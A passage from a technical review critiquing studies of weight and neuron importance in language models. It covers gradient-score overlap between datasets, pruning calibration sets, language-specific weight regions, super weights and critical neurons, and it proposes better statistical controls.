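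Chance is also higher than this formula suggests, because the score of a weight contains the weight itself, which is the same for both texts. Write each score as |w||g|, where g is the gradient, and suppose that the gradients on the two texts are unrelated to each other and to the weights. The mean of w² then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\,|g|\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[g^2]}$$

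If weights and gradients both follow bell curves centred on zero, two texts with unrelated gradients would have an overlap of 0.64. Shuffling one text's scores among the weights would lower this to (2/π)², or 0.41. Against that baseline, any two texts would appear to overlap more than chance, because a large weight raises the score in both. Shuffling the gradients and leaving the weights in place gives a fairer baseline.

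The overlap within datasets is the best evidence that chance doesn't explain everything. More unequal scores in the deep layers would lower the chance overlap even for pairs of texts from the same dataset, yet Wang and colleagues found that overlap within a dataset stays level. For two datasets with different distributions, the chance overlap is the geometric mean of the two within-dataset values. If the values in the table for MMLU (0.70) and HumanEval (0.72) came from chance, the overlap between them would be about 0.71. The actual overlap is 0.18, so in at least one of the two datasets, the texts tend to have their large scores on the same weights.

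More unequal scores could still explain part of the fall in overlap between datasets, if growing agreement among similar texts offset their effect within datasets and kept the overlap there level. Separating the two effects requires the mean and mean square of the scores in each layer, which take almost no extra computation once the scores exist.

### The next token and the answer format

Texts from the same dataset often share a format as well as a subject. In a multiple-choice test, they usually have the same layout, end with the same cue for an answer, and have a letter such as A or B as the next token. These similarities could affect the overlap considerably, because Wang and colleagues score each weight by its effect on the logit of the next token.

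Shared prompt endings affect the scores of deep layers most, because those scores depend heavily on the final token position. After the last layer's attention step, no information moves between positions, so that layer's feed-forward weights can affect the next-token logit only through the final position. One layer earlier, the other positions can contribute only through the one remaining attention step. If a history question and a biology question both end with "Answer:", the final position holds the same token in both.

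At a single position, the gradient for a weight from input j to unit i is the incoming value $x_j$ times the downstream sensitivity $\delta_i$. Ignoring the weights' own sizes, the overlap between two texts then splits into two factors:

$$\cos\left(\lvert\delta\rvert, \lvert\delta'\rvert\right)\cdot\cos\left(\lvert x\rvert, \lvert x'\rvert\right)$$

*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, derives a similar decomposition for the gradients of the loss. Two responses can have closely aligned gradients only if their prediction errors and their internal activations are both similar. For the logit of a token, the backward pass starts from that token's entry in the output matrix, so it starts from the same vector for any two questions that lead to the answer B, whatever their subjects. If the activations have a cosine of 0.8, sensitivities with a cosine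 of 0.9 would give an overlap of 0.72, while a cosine of 0.3 would give 0.24. The choice of answer token could therefore produce differences as large as those in the table.

Answering a multiple-choice question also involves some computation that has nothing to do with its subject, such as matching the chosen option to its letter, which is the same task in law as in chemistry. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found that models represent which option they have chosen right after processing the last option, and that a representation of its letter emerges later.

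Wang and colleagues suggest that the answers in BoolQ and MMLU may explain a slight rise in overlap in the last layers. The same explanation could apply to much of the deeper half of the model. HellaSwag, MMLU and SIQA are all multiple-choice tests. Subject can hardly explain the overlap of 0.63 between HellaSwag and MMLU, since HellaSwag consists of everyday scenes and MMLU of exam questions. PIQA's questions are about everyday objects, so it seems closer to HellaSwag in subject, but the overlap between them is only 0.32.

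PIQA is also a multiple-choice test, so format could explain its low overlap with the other tests only if its prompts presented the options differently, for instance without letters. The paper doesn't print the prompts. HumanEval's high overlap with itself could come from subject or format, because all its problems give a Python function to complete.

A proper control would vary subject and format separately. Researchers could write each history and programming question in two versions, one ending with a letter and the other with the answer in words. If the subject determines which deep weights matter, a lettered history question should overlap more with a history question answered in words than with a lettered programming question. An easier check would compare only texts with different next tokens.

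### The same problem in different formats

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, ran half of this control, although they scored feed-forward neurons instead of weights. They wrote 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, so that "44 + 22 =" became "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". They used 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. For each model and format, they estimated every neuron's effect with attribution patching, with the plus and minus signs swapped in the second prompt, and selected the top 1% of neurons.

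They compared these sets by their Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with digits | Approximate share of top neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Two random sets of this size would have about 1% of their neurons in common, so the formats share more neurons than expected by chance. But changing only a problem's notation replaces about three-quarters or more of its top neurons. A low overlap between two datasets is therefore weak evidence that they require different abilities.

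The models also failed at most of the problems in words, so some of the difference may arise because they did not do the arithmetic at all. Consistent with this, de Varda and colleagues found that models relied more on the neurons for digits when they solved a problem in words correctly than when they got it wrong. The correlation was significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. Actually replacing these neurons' activations, instead of estimating the effect with a gradient, confirmed the link. Overlap can thus be informative about behaviour when the comparison holds the problem constant.

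The amount of overlap also depends on how many neurons a researcher counts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the top neurons for arithmetic in symbols, in code and in word problems. The highest-ranked neurons were a small core shared by all three formats, while neurons further down the ranking were increasingly specific to one format. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, so it could be high for two texts even if most of their moderately active weights differed.

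### Pruning with different calibration sets

If some weights serve particular tasks, pruning a model with text from one task as the calibration set should protect that task and related ones at the expense of others. Wang and colleagues tested this by pruning half the weights of three models, once calibrating on MMLU and once on SIQA. They report that, except with Llama-2-7B, calibrating on SIQA "always" gave better results on SIQA, PIQA and HellaSwag, the three tests they consider closer to SIQA.

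The published scores support this only weakly. The table shows how many more questions each model answered correctly after calibration on SIQA than after calibration on MMLU, assuming 256 questions per test, a number inferred from the scores.

| Model | SIQA | PIQA | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −3 | +1 | −6 | −1 |
| Llama-2-13B | +2 | 0 | +3 | −12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 0 | +1 | −14 |

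On the three supposedly related tests, SIQA calibration won four of the nine comparisons, tied three and lost two. The wins totaled seven questions and the losses nine. Leaving out Llama-2-7B, as Wang and colleagues do, gives three wins, three ties and a total gain of six questions out of 1,536. HellaSwag is also an odd choice for this test because it overlaps more with MMLU (0.63) than with SIQA (0.57), so by their own measure, calibrating on MMLU should have protected it better.

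The results on MMLU are more convincing. All three models answered more MMLU questions correctly when calibrated on MMLU than on SIQA, by 27 questions in total. Some of this gap may reflect general damage, since the models calibrated on SIQA also had higher perplexity on WikiText-2. A comparison with C4 avoids that problem, because the models calibrated on MMLU answered 3, 3 and 12 more questions correctly than those calibrated on C4, despite having slightly higher perplexity.

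The SIQA results are inconsistent across models. After calibration on SIQA instead of C4, the two Llama-2 models answered 6 and 5 fewer SIQA questions correctly, while Llama-3-8B answered 16 more correctly. But Llama-3-8B got the same SIQA score after calibration on MMLU, so its gain can't be specific to calibration on SIQA.

An earlier version of the experiment suggests how noisy the scores are. In their 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues calibrated on BoolQ and SIQA with hand-set layer sparsities. For the two Llama-2 models, SIQA calibration beat BoolQ calibration in five of six comparisons on PIQA, MMLU and SIQA and tied the sixth, which looks much better for their hypothesis. However, Llama-2-13B calibrated on SIQA scored 47.27% on MMLU in the preprint and 40.23% in the later version. The difference is 18 questions, more than any in the table, even though both versions used the same calibration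 dataset and overall sparsity.

The check also can't show whether the specialised weights are in the deep layers, because changing the calibration set changes which weights Wanda removes from every layer. To test this, one could prune the shallow half using C4 and the deep half using MMLU, then swap the two datasets. If the hypothesis is right, only the choice of dataset for the deep half should have much effect on MMLU scores.

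Other pruning studies suggest that the calibration set can matter, though not always as the similarity between tasks would predict. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) compared nine calibration sets. The choice hardly affected paraphrase detection scores but greatly affected sentiment classification scores, and WikiText-2 could be a much better calibration set for some of the tasks that were sensitive to the choice. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) argues that pruning only appears robust to the calibration set because researchers average over many tests, which hides gains and losses on particular abilities.

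Two studies of mixture-of-experts models report gains on tasks that match the calibration data. *AIMER* (2026) found that adding code to the calibration data substantially improved programming in several settings, although no mixture was best for all abilities. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026), calibrating on maths problems gave 40.8% on a maths test and 58.5% on MMLU, while calibrating on C4 gave 38.9% and 61.7%. Specialisation predicts this kind of crossover. But the unpruned model scored only 36.5% and 56.3%, so pruning improved both scores with either calibration set, which makes it hard to attribute the differences to protecting weights that the model needs.

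### Similar sentences

Wang and colleagues also tested whether deep-layer overlap reflects meaning. They used 256 sentence pairs rated for similarity from each of two benchmarks, STS-B and SICK, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between these ratings and the overlap in the deep layers.

| Model | STS-B | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.43 | 0.52 |

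All the correlations are clearly above zero. With 256 pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly 0.1, so the differences between models on STS-B are too large to be mostly due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 13B model may represent abilities more densely in its weights, which would make the overlap a less direct measure of meaning. This doesn't explain why Llama-7B has the lowest correlation, since the model with the highest is the same size.

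The experiment doesn't compare the overlap with simpler measures. Sentences with similar meanings often share words, and they may lead the model to predict the same next token. Either could raise the overlap even if no weights are specialised for meaning. Two simpler measures are the cosine similarity between the sentences' averaged hidden states, which needs no backward pass, and the number of shared words, which needs no model. If these correlate with the similarity scores as well as the overlap does, the experiment shows that information about meaning reaches the gradients, but gives no reason to conclude anything more about the weights.

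Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) later got a less encouraging result with the same benchmark and model. In *GradientSpace*, they computed gradients for 500 STS-B pairs in Llama-2-7B and found that the gradients' cosine similarity correlated poorly with the similarity of the sentences' embeddings. They used signed gradients of the loss with respect to LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights added for fine-tuning, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Signs can make a large difference. If two weights have gradients of 1 and −1 on one text and −1 and 1 on another, the signed cosine is −1 and the absolute cosine is 1. Both texts depend on the same weights, but training on them would push those weights in opposite directions.

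Sridharan and colleagues also sorted 12,000 training examples into seven groups by gradient. The examples came in equal parts from finance, creative writing, programming and maths, but the groups didn't follow these domains closely. One combined programming terms such as "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", and another combined "prime" and "matrix" with "array" and "loop". Fine-tuning a separate adapter on each group gave Llama-2-7B an accuracy of 59.1% on the mixed data, compared with 53.3% when they grouped examples by embedding. Gradients therefore seem useful for deciding which examples belong together, and human domain labels may be a poor guide.

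A separate question is how much of that information concerns wording. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) had another model paraphrase 988 prompts and their responses. They then tried to identify the original of each paraphrase among five candidates with similar wording by comparing loss gradients in a model with 1.2 billion weights. The original had the most similar gradient 99.3% of the time. When they kept the paraphrased prompt but let the model write a new response, the success rate fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing.

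In that harder setting, single weight matrices did best in the first and last layers and worst in the middle. This doesn't fit the simple idea that similarity of meaning shows up more clearly in deeper layers. Hinterleitner and colleagues compared signed gradients over whole responses, so the result may not apply to Wang and colleagues' scores for a single next token. It does show that the gradients of two texts about the same question can be hardly more alike than those of texts about different questions.

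### Removing what all texts share

Comparing gradients or scores is more informative after subtracting what all the texts have in common. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did something similar with 800 examples from two datasets of insecure code, one with an educational framing. It computed the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients, then subtracted the mean of each column of the resulting matrix.

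For overlap scores, one could subtract each weight's average score over many texts before taking the cosine. Suppose three weights score 10, 1 and 0 on one text and 10, 0 and 1 on another. The overlap is 0.99, mostly because the first weight has the same large score on both. If the weights average 10, 0.5 and 0.5 over a large collection, subtracting these averages leaves 0, 0.5 and −0.5 for the first text and 0, −0.5 and 0.5 for the second. The cosine is then −1, because the texts differ on the other two weights. Doing this for each layer would show whether the high overlap in the second layer of Llama-2-7B comes from weights that have large scores on all input.

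Comparing only the most extreme weights would be an even sharper test. The extreme weights for different tasks lie mostly in the same layers, but they could still be entirely different weights. Datta and colleagues found 6,665 extreme weights in one layer of Gemma3-12B, which has 224 million weights. Two random sets of that size would share only 0.2 weights on average, so even a few dozen shared between maths problems and programming problems would be far more than chance. Masking the set for one task and measuring the damage to the other would then show whether each task depends on the shared weights or the separate ones.

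## Small groups of weights with large effects

If removing a group of weights damages a skill, the weights may be specialised for that skill, or they may be load-bearing, meaning that the model needs them for any text at all. Removing the weights should also damage unrelated skills if the weights are load-bearing, but not if they are specialised.

A drop in a single skill isn't enough to show specialisation, because a difficult task may fail first under any kind of damage. These imaginary results would be convincing:

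| Weights removed | Maths score | Programming score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% |
| Set chosen for maths | 20% | 58% |
| Set chosen for programming | 78% | 15% |
| Random set of the same size | 79% | 60% |

Removing the programming set leaves maths performance almost intact, so maths is not simply the more fragile test. Removing the maths set alone could not have shown this.

The random set shows how much damage comes from zeroing that many weights. A magnitude-matched control, a set of other weights of similar size, is also useful. The weight-times-gradient score includes the weight as a factor, so high-scoring weights tend to be large, and zeroing large weights changes the model more. Zeroing 1,000 weights of 0.1 moves the model a squared distance of 10 in weight space, compared with 0.4 for 1,000 weights of 0.02.

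### Regions for individual languages

*Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the weights behind language ability by fine-tuning a model on six languages and selecting the weights that changed least. A few months later, *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead scored each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its loss gradient. The researchers trained Llama-2 further on 100,000 samples each of Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese, and added up each weight's scores during training.

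To find the weights specific to one language, the researchers took the 1% with the highest scores for that language and excluded any that were also in the top or bottom 1% for any of the other five languages. They then set these language-specific weights to zero. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-2-7B before and after they did this for Russian.

| Test language | Role in choosing the region | Before | After | Increase |
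|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Target | 12.06 | 41.38 | 243% |
| Arabic | Excluded | 6.77 | 7.07 | 4% |
| Chinese | Excluded | 8.56 | 8.88 | 4% |
| Ukrainian | None | 9.41 | 22.62 | 140% |
| Italian | None | 14.86 | 16.27 | 10% |
| Persian | None | 6.51 | 6.89 | 6% |
| Japanese | None | 10.89 | 11.12 | 2% |

The effect on Arabic and Chinese is small partly because the method excludes from its selection weights that score highly for those languages. Languages that had no role in the selection are a fairer test, and the damage is selective there too. Perplexity rises sharply on Ukrainian but hardly changes on Italian, Persian and Japanese. In another experiment, removing a random 3% of every matrix raised perplexity by 11% to 17% across 11 languages, so the small increases here may result only from the number of weights removed.

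Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect on Ukrainian to its similarity to Russian in sentence structure and other elements. The two languages also share most of their alphabet, so the region could have more to do with Cyrillic letters than with grammar. Testing a Slavic language in Latin script, such as Polish, would help separate these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues report similar results for the regions of the other five languages, which provides the crossover that a single region could not. Their main control is weaker because it removes the lowest-scoring weights, which have almost no effect according to the method's scores. Removing random or magnitude-matched weights would be a stricter comparison.

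They also removed the Arabic region and tested the model on an Arabic version of MMLU, leaving out questions whose correct answer was A. Accuracy fell from 25.6% to 1.5%, whereas it was 26.7% after removing the Vietnamese region. The drop may reflect a shift towards answering A rather than a loss of Arabic. The average probability of option A rose from 0.36 to 0.64, and a model that always chose A would score zero on these questions, however well it understood them. The perplexity results are therefore better evidence of specialisation.

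### Knocking out skills without gradients

Other researchers find specialised parts by removing them directly. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, remove attention heads by setting their outputs to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so choosing five one at a time, by trying every head at each step, takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. They manage with 100 to 200 by switching off a different random subset of heads in each evaluation and fitting the model's accuracy y with a sum:

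$$y \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{removed}} x_j$$

Here β₀ is the accuracy with every head in place, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing head j. The fit includes a penalty that pushes most $x_j$ to zero, on the assumption that only a few heads matter for any one skill. Bair and colleagues then remove the five heads with the most negative $x_j$.

The table gives some of the resulting changes in percentage points, with standard deviations over three random seeds. The general score is the average of four tests: HellaSwag, BoolQ, MMLU and a set of science questions.

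| Model | Skill | Change in skill | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Maths word problems | −60.5 ± 4.4 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths word problems | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Programming | −49.0 ± 4.3 | −1.8 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | −11.7 ± 3.8 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swearing | −80.0 ± 6.0 | −0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rhyming | −18.3 ± 4.5 | −2.7 ± 0.3 |

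The heads also affect accuracy on datasets other than the one Bair and colleagues used to find them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads they found with word problems (from the GSM8K test) reduced accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, and the heads they found with plain arithmetic reduced accuracy on word problems by 37.2 points.

The gap between skill and general scores may exaggerate how specialised the heads are. The general tests require a choice between the answers provided, whereas a word problem requires several correct steps in a row. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it solves 77% of the problems. At 80% per step, it solves 33%. Mild damage to any ability needed for writing long answers could greatly lower the maths score and hardly affect the general one. Testing the maths heads on programming, and the programming heads on maths, is a better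 check because both tasks require written solutions.

The procedure also makes the heads in the table look more specialised by excluding some that several tasks needed. Bair and colleagues found a few of these "universal" heads in the first two layers of most of the models, alongside the specialised ones. Removing one universal head from Llama-3.1-8B reduced the average maths score by 81.3 points, the programming score by 63.4 and the general score by 37.9. Without it, the model often repeated a sentence of its reasoning over and over.

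A head that seems specific to a skill may instead serve a test format, such as multiple choice. In the two smaller Llama models, with one and three billion weights, removing a single head reduced scores on MMLU and a test of hazardous knowledge to chance without affecting the other general tests. Both are multiple-choice knowledge tests with a very similar structure, and Bair and colleagues suggest that the head serves this format.

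They describe the heads they identified as necessary but not sufficient. When they kept the heads for a task and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly. Other evidence is needed to show what a head does. For example, two of the maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B account for most of the lost accuracy, and an earlier study of arithmetic found that one attends to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

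In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) disable skills by training small edits to the weights, without removing anything. They add a low-rank change to each attention and feed-forward matrix, which can slightly alter every weight in it. In most experiments, the change is a sum of two column-times-row products. Gradient descent adjusts the change until the model no longer prefers correct answers to incorrect ones, while a penalty keeps it from affecting how the model handles ordinary text.

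They compared this with eight other methods on Llama-3.2-1B. For each of those methods, they corrupted the ten components it ranked as most important with noise. One task was to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two.

| Method | Drop in accuracy on names | Perplexity | Accuracy on 24 other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| Attribution patching | 0.30 | 19.7 | 0.25 |
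| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 90.8 | 0.03 |
| SCALPEL | 0.43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |

The trained edit is far more selective, but on some tasks it removes only slightly more correct answers than the strongest alternative. Each test set has 20 to 40 examples, so the edit's lead on translation, common sense and moral reasoning is about one question.

The comparison also favours SCALPEL because only its edits are trained to preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues show that a small change can disable one skill with little effect on others. But the skill may not have been stored in the directions they changed, because an edit could lower accuracy by interfering with the final choice between answers without affecting the underlying knowledge.

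### Weights that the whole model needs

Zhang and colleagues also looked for weights that matter in every language. They added up each weight's scores for all six training languages and removed the top-scoring 3% of weights in each matrix. Perplexity rose above 40,000 in all 11 languages they list for both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. In Arabic, for example, the 7B model's perplexity rose from 6.8 to 127,208, but only to 7.9 when a random 3% was removed. In further experiments, removing only the top 1% destroyed the model's ability in 30 languages.

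The removed weights have been called a core linguistic region. They seem to be weights the model needs for all tasks, more than weights specialised for language, because a model that can't produce coherent text will fail at everything else too. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so giving every token equal probability would give a perplexity of 32,000. After the removal, the model's perplexity is even higher, which means it assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

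The damage was concentrated in a few rows and columns of the matrices. In Llama-2-13B, removing one high-scoring dimension from every layer raised perplexity to 5,218, while removing a random one had no noticeable effect. Llama-2 also multiplies each entry of a normalised vector by a learned weight. When Zhang and colleagues reset just one of these weights in an early layer to its initial value, perplexity rose from 5.9 to 83,224.

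Two dimensions with unusually large activations accounted for much, but not all, of the effect. When the researchers kept those two dimensions, removing the highest-scoring remaining dimension raised perplexity only to 11, but removing three raised it to 78 and removing ten to 513,998.

Datta and colleagues removed far fewer weights. They fine-tuned LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B on data for each type of task, then ranked all the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices by WAG, their signed version of the score. They computed the gradients on that task's evaluation set. They masked up to two weights per million and tested the models on HumanEval, its extended version HumanEval+, GSM8K and HellaSwag. In separate runs, they masked the weights with the lowest WAG, the highest WAG and the largest absolute WAG. They repeated these runs with the weights ranked by gradient alone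 and by weight value alone.

Masking weights by WAG made scores collapse rapidly across the three models and four tests, though the speed varied. In LLaMA3.2-3B, masking about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, reduced scores to near zero on most of the tests. Masking the same number by gradient or magnitude did not cause a consistent collapse.

In one example, Qwen3-4B was asked how much each person got when Greg, out walking with his three younger siblings, found $20 and split it equally. Masking 8,000 weights chosen by highest WAG or by absolute WAG made the model repeat a single token endlessly. When the lowest-WAG weights were masked instead, it wrote a fluent answer but divided by three rather than four. All six versions masked by gradient or magnitude correctly answered $5.

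The experiments don't include a set of random weights for comparison, but this is a minor gap. Zhang and colleagues removed about 200 million random weights from Llama-2-7B and caused only moderate damage, so removing 1,500 would almost certainly have no noticeable effect. The comparison with the largest weights makes it unlikely that size alone explains the collapse. Location could still explain it, because most of the WAG-selected weights are in the last layers. Masking random weights of similar size from the same rows and columns would test that.

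It is also unclear whether the model needs these weights in general or only for particular tasks, because Datta and colleagues chose and tested each set on the same task. The endless repetition suggests general damage, while the mistake about Greg looks more like a lapse in reasoning. Masking the weights they chose for GSM8K and then testing the model on HumanEval would help settle the question.

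### Super weights and critical neurons

Finding weights with large effects doesn't require gradients. In 2025, Yu and colleagues described "super weights", single weights whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. They found these weights in one forward pass by tracing exceptionally large activations back to individual weights in the down matrices of feed-forward layers. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the removal in five models at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five, for example from 9.6 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B.

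The damage looked smaller on multiple-choice questions. OLMo-7B's accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. A badly damaged model can still rank four given answers, so the measured severity of a collapse depends on the test. Datta and colleagues required free-form answers, and a model that can't stop repeating itself will score zero on those even if it retains the relevant knowledge.

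Subramanian and colleagues also removed the largest weights from five other models and saw no measurable effect. This is consistent with Datta and colleagues' view that a weight's size alone is a poor guide to its effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all models collapse when they lose their super weights, but this doesn't follow, because they never searched those five models for weights that cause extreme activations.

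In OLMo-1B, nine weight positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 passages tested, while the next most consistent position did so on only 63%. A score that compares texts with one another would reveal little about these nine weights, because they are active on every input.

Weight-times-gradient scores may even miss such weights, because normalisation can make a super weight's score far too low if the weight produces a dominant entry in the residual stream. This doesn't always happen, since the high-scoring dimensions that Zhang and colleagues found included the two with extreme activations. It would be simple to check how many known super weights have top WAG scores.

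Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for neurons instead, in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They added random noise to the input 100 times, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed on average, and masked them from the top down until perplexity on a short text rose at least tenfold. Masking 3 to 45 neurons was enough in every model, and most of those neurons were in the down matrices of the outer layers. They found the same neurons with texts in five languages.

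The damage from masking neurons varied enormously between models. Masking three neurons in Gemma-7B raised perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, while masking 45 in Qwen2.5-32B raised it from 7.4 to 101. In three models with about 70 billion weights, scores on seven benchmarks fell to exactly zero. Two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, where random guessing would earn some points, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

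Qin and colleagues masked three neurons in a 72-billion-weight model and describe them as three out of 1.1 billion. But a model of that size has only a few million hidden units by the usual count, so the share is closer to one in a million. Each neuron also involves thousands of weights. For example, a single output of a down matrix in Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 incoming weights.

They then masked every combination of the four critical neurons in two smaller models. The table shows the highest perplexity for each number of masked neurons.

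| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

If the four neurons in the 1B model affected the loss independently, masking all of them would raise perplexity to about 19.6. Apparently any one of the four is enough to keep the model working, and removing neurons one at a time can't reveal this redundancy.

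Qin and colleagues found that ranking neurons by the gradient of perplexity was much less effective. Masking 1,000 neurons chosen this way in models of about 70 billion weights did only limited damage. Their ranking used only the size of the gradient, so the result doesn't show how activation times gradient, the closest equivalent of WAG for neurons, would perform.

### From collapse to explanation

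Datta and colleagues suggest that their theorems help explain why masking so few weights does so much damage. But the theorems cover only small proportional changes, and masking 1,500 weights sets ε = −1 for each, which is a perturbation of length √1500, or about 39.

The first-order estimate fails here. It predicts that masking the weights with the most negative WAG scores will reduce the loss, but the model collapses. Large absolute scores help find weights that the model needs, but most of the damage must come from the higher-order terms that the theorems leave out. Multiplying the selected weights by 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and then 0 would show where the prediction starts to fail.

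A collapse is also weak evidence of what the weights do. Suppose a network computes f = s·g(x), where g does all the processing of the input x and s is a single weight that scales the result. The weight-times-gradient score of s equals the whole output, and setting s to zero makes the output zero. Yet s contains no information about the input and plays no part in computing g.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence that Llama-2-7B depends heavily on a small group of its weights. Setting the top 1% to zero raised the model's perplexity on English to more than four million. They then trained the model on Chinese text only. When training could change the removed weights, 2,000 samples brought perplexity down to 6.1 on Chinese and 14.4 on English, which is close to normal. When the researchers kept those weights at zero, the model needed 200,000 samples to reach 6.2 on Chinese, and its perplexity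 on English was still 5,302.

They take this to mean the region encodes competence across languages. But 2,000 samples of Chinese can't have taught the model English, so most of its English must have survived in the other 99% of the weights. The removed weights seem to have provided something every language needs and that the model could quickly relearn, such as the right scale for certain dimensions.

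Training the weights a model depends on most also isn't necessarily a good way to teach it something new. Subramanian and colleagues trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights in OLMo-1B, which they treat as its super weights, and kept all the others fixed. Accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down matrices, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.2%.

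### Practical uses

Knowing which weights have large effects could still be useful for protecting them. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B further on Arabic with the top 5% of weights fixed, perplexity on Arabic was almost the same as when they trained all the weights (3.56 instead of 3.57). The model also forgot much less Chinese, with a perplexity of 91 instead of 563. They didn't compare this with fixing a random 5%, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from protecting these particular weights.

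Datta and colleagues tried WAG in four applications. One was expert allocation, or deciding how many small trainable modules (experts) to add to each layer. Another was quantization, which stores most weights in 4 bits each and keeps the important ones at higher precision. They also used WAG to choose which layers to update when making a model forget certain training examples, and which layer to edit when changing a single fact.

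The table compares the strongest alternative with the best WAG version, or with absolute WAG where the other versions weren't tried. The first four rows are average percentage scores. The last two measure forgetting on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Each figure has a standard error from three runs, and the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

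| Use | Model | Alternative | WAG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert allocation | LLaMA3.2-3B | 60.77 ± 0.36 | 61.87 ± 2.05 | 1.10 ± 2.08 |
| Expert allocation | Gemma3-12B | 83.33 ± 0.84 | 84.40 ± 0.37 | 1.07 ± 0.92 |
| Quantization | LLaMA3.2-3B | 34.76 ± 0.54 | 35.21 ± 1.63 | 0.45 ± 1.72 |
| Quantization | Gemma3-12B | 52.69 ± 0.37 | 53.25 ± 1.25 | 0.56 ± 1.30 |
| Forgetting | LLaMA3.2-3B | 0.497 ± 0.056 | 0.589 ± 0.006 | 0.092 ± 0.056 |
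| Forgetting | Gemma3-12B | 0.289 ± 0.031 | 0.360 ± 0.008 | 0.071 ± 0.032 |

With three runs per method, a difference has to be at least about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the six differences is that large. All six are in WAG's favour, but choosing the best of several versions makes that more likely.

The best version for expert allocation also changes from model to model. Ranking by the lowest WAG did best on LLaMA3.2-3B, and ranking by absolute WAG did best on Gemma3-12B. On LLaMA3.2-3B, absolute WAG scored 60.27, below two of the fixed allocations that ignore the model's weights. A user would need to know in advance which version to choose.

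In the quantization results on LLaMA3.2-3B, WAG scored 35.2, compared with 29.2 for randomly chosen groups of weights, a difference of about two standard errors. But a score based on Optimal Brain Surgeon did almost as well as WAG. Datta and colleagues computed the WAG gradients on the evaluation set, which may have given WAG an advantage over alternatives that never used that set.

The evidence is strongest for the effect on forgetting. On a second measure, which compares the model's behaviour before and after the update, ranking by the highest WAG improved Gemma3-12B's result from 0.449 ± 0.012 to 0.513 ± 0.004, a difference of about five standard errors. The method updates only the 75% of layers that WAG ranks highest, whereas the alternative updates all of them, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right layers and how much from updating fewer.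 Updating a random 75% of the layers would be the natural control, and would probably save much of the same time.

Datta and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.38% in fact editing over choosing the layer by causal tests, but they give no error estimates. The gain comes mainly from Gemma3-12B, whose overall score on one dataset rose from 0.751 to 0.810. On LLaMA3.2-3B, the overall score rose by less than 0.003 on two of the four datasets, stayed the same on a third and fell by about 0.01 on the fourth.

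## From single weights to directions in weight space

A list of active weights would go a long way towards explaining a model if each weight had a job of its own. A layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights shows that this need not be so:

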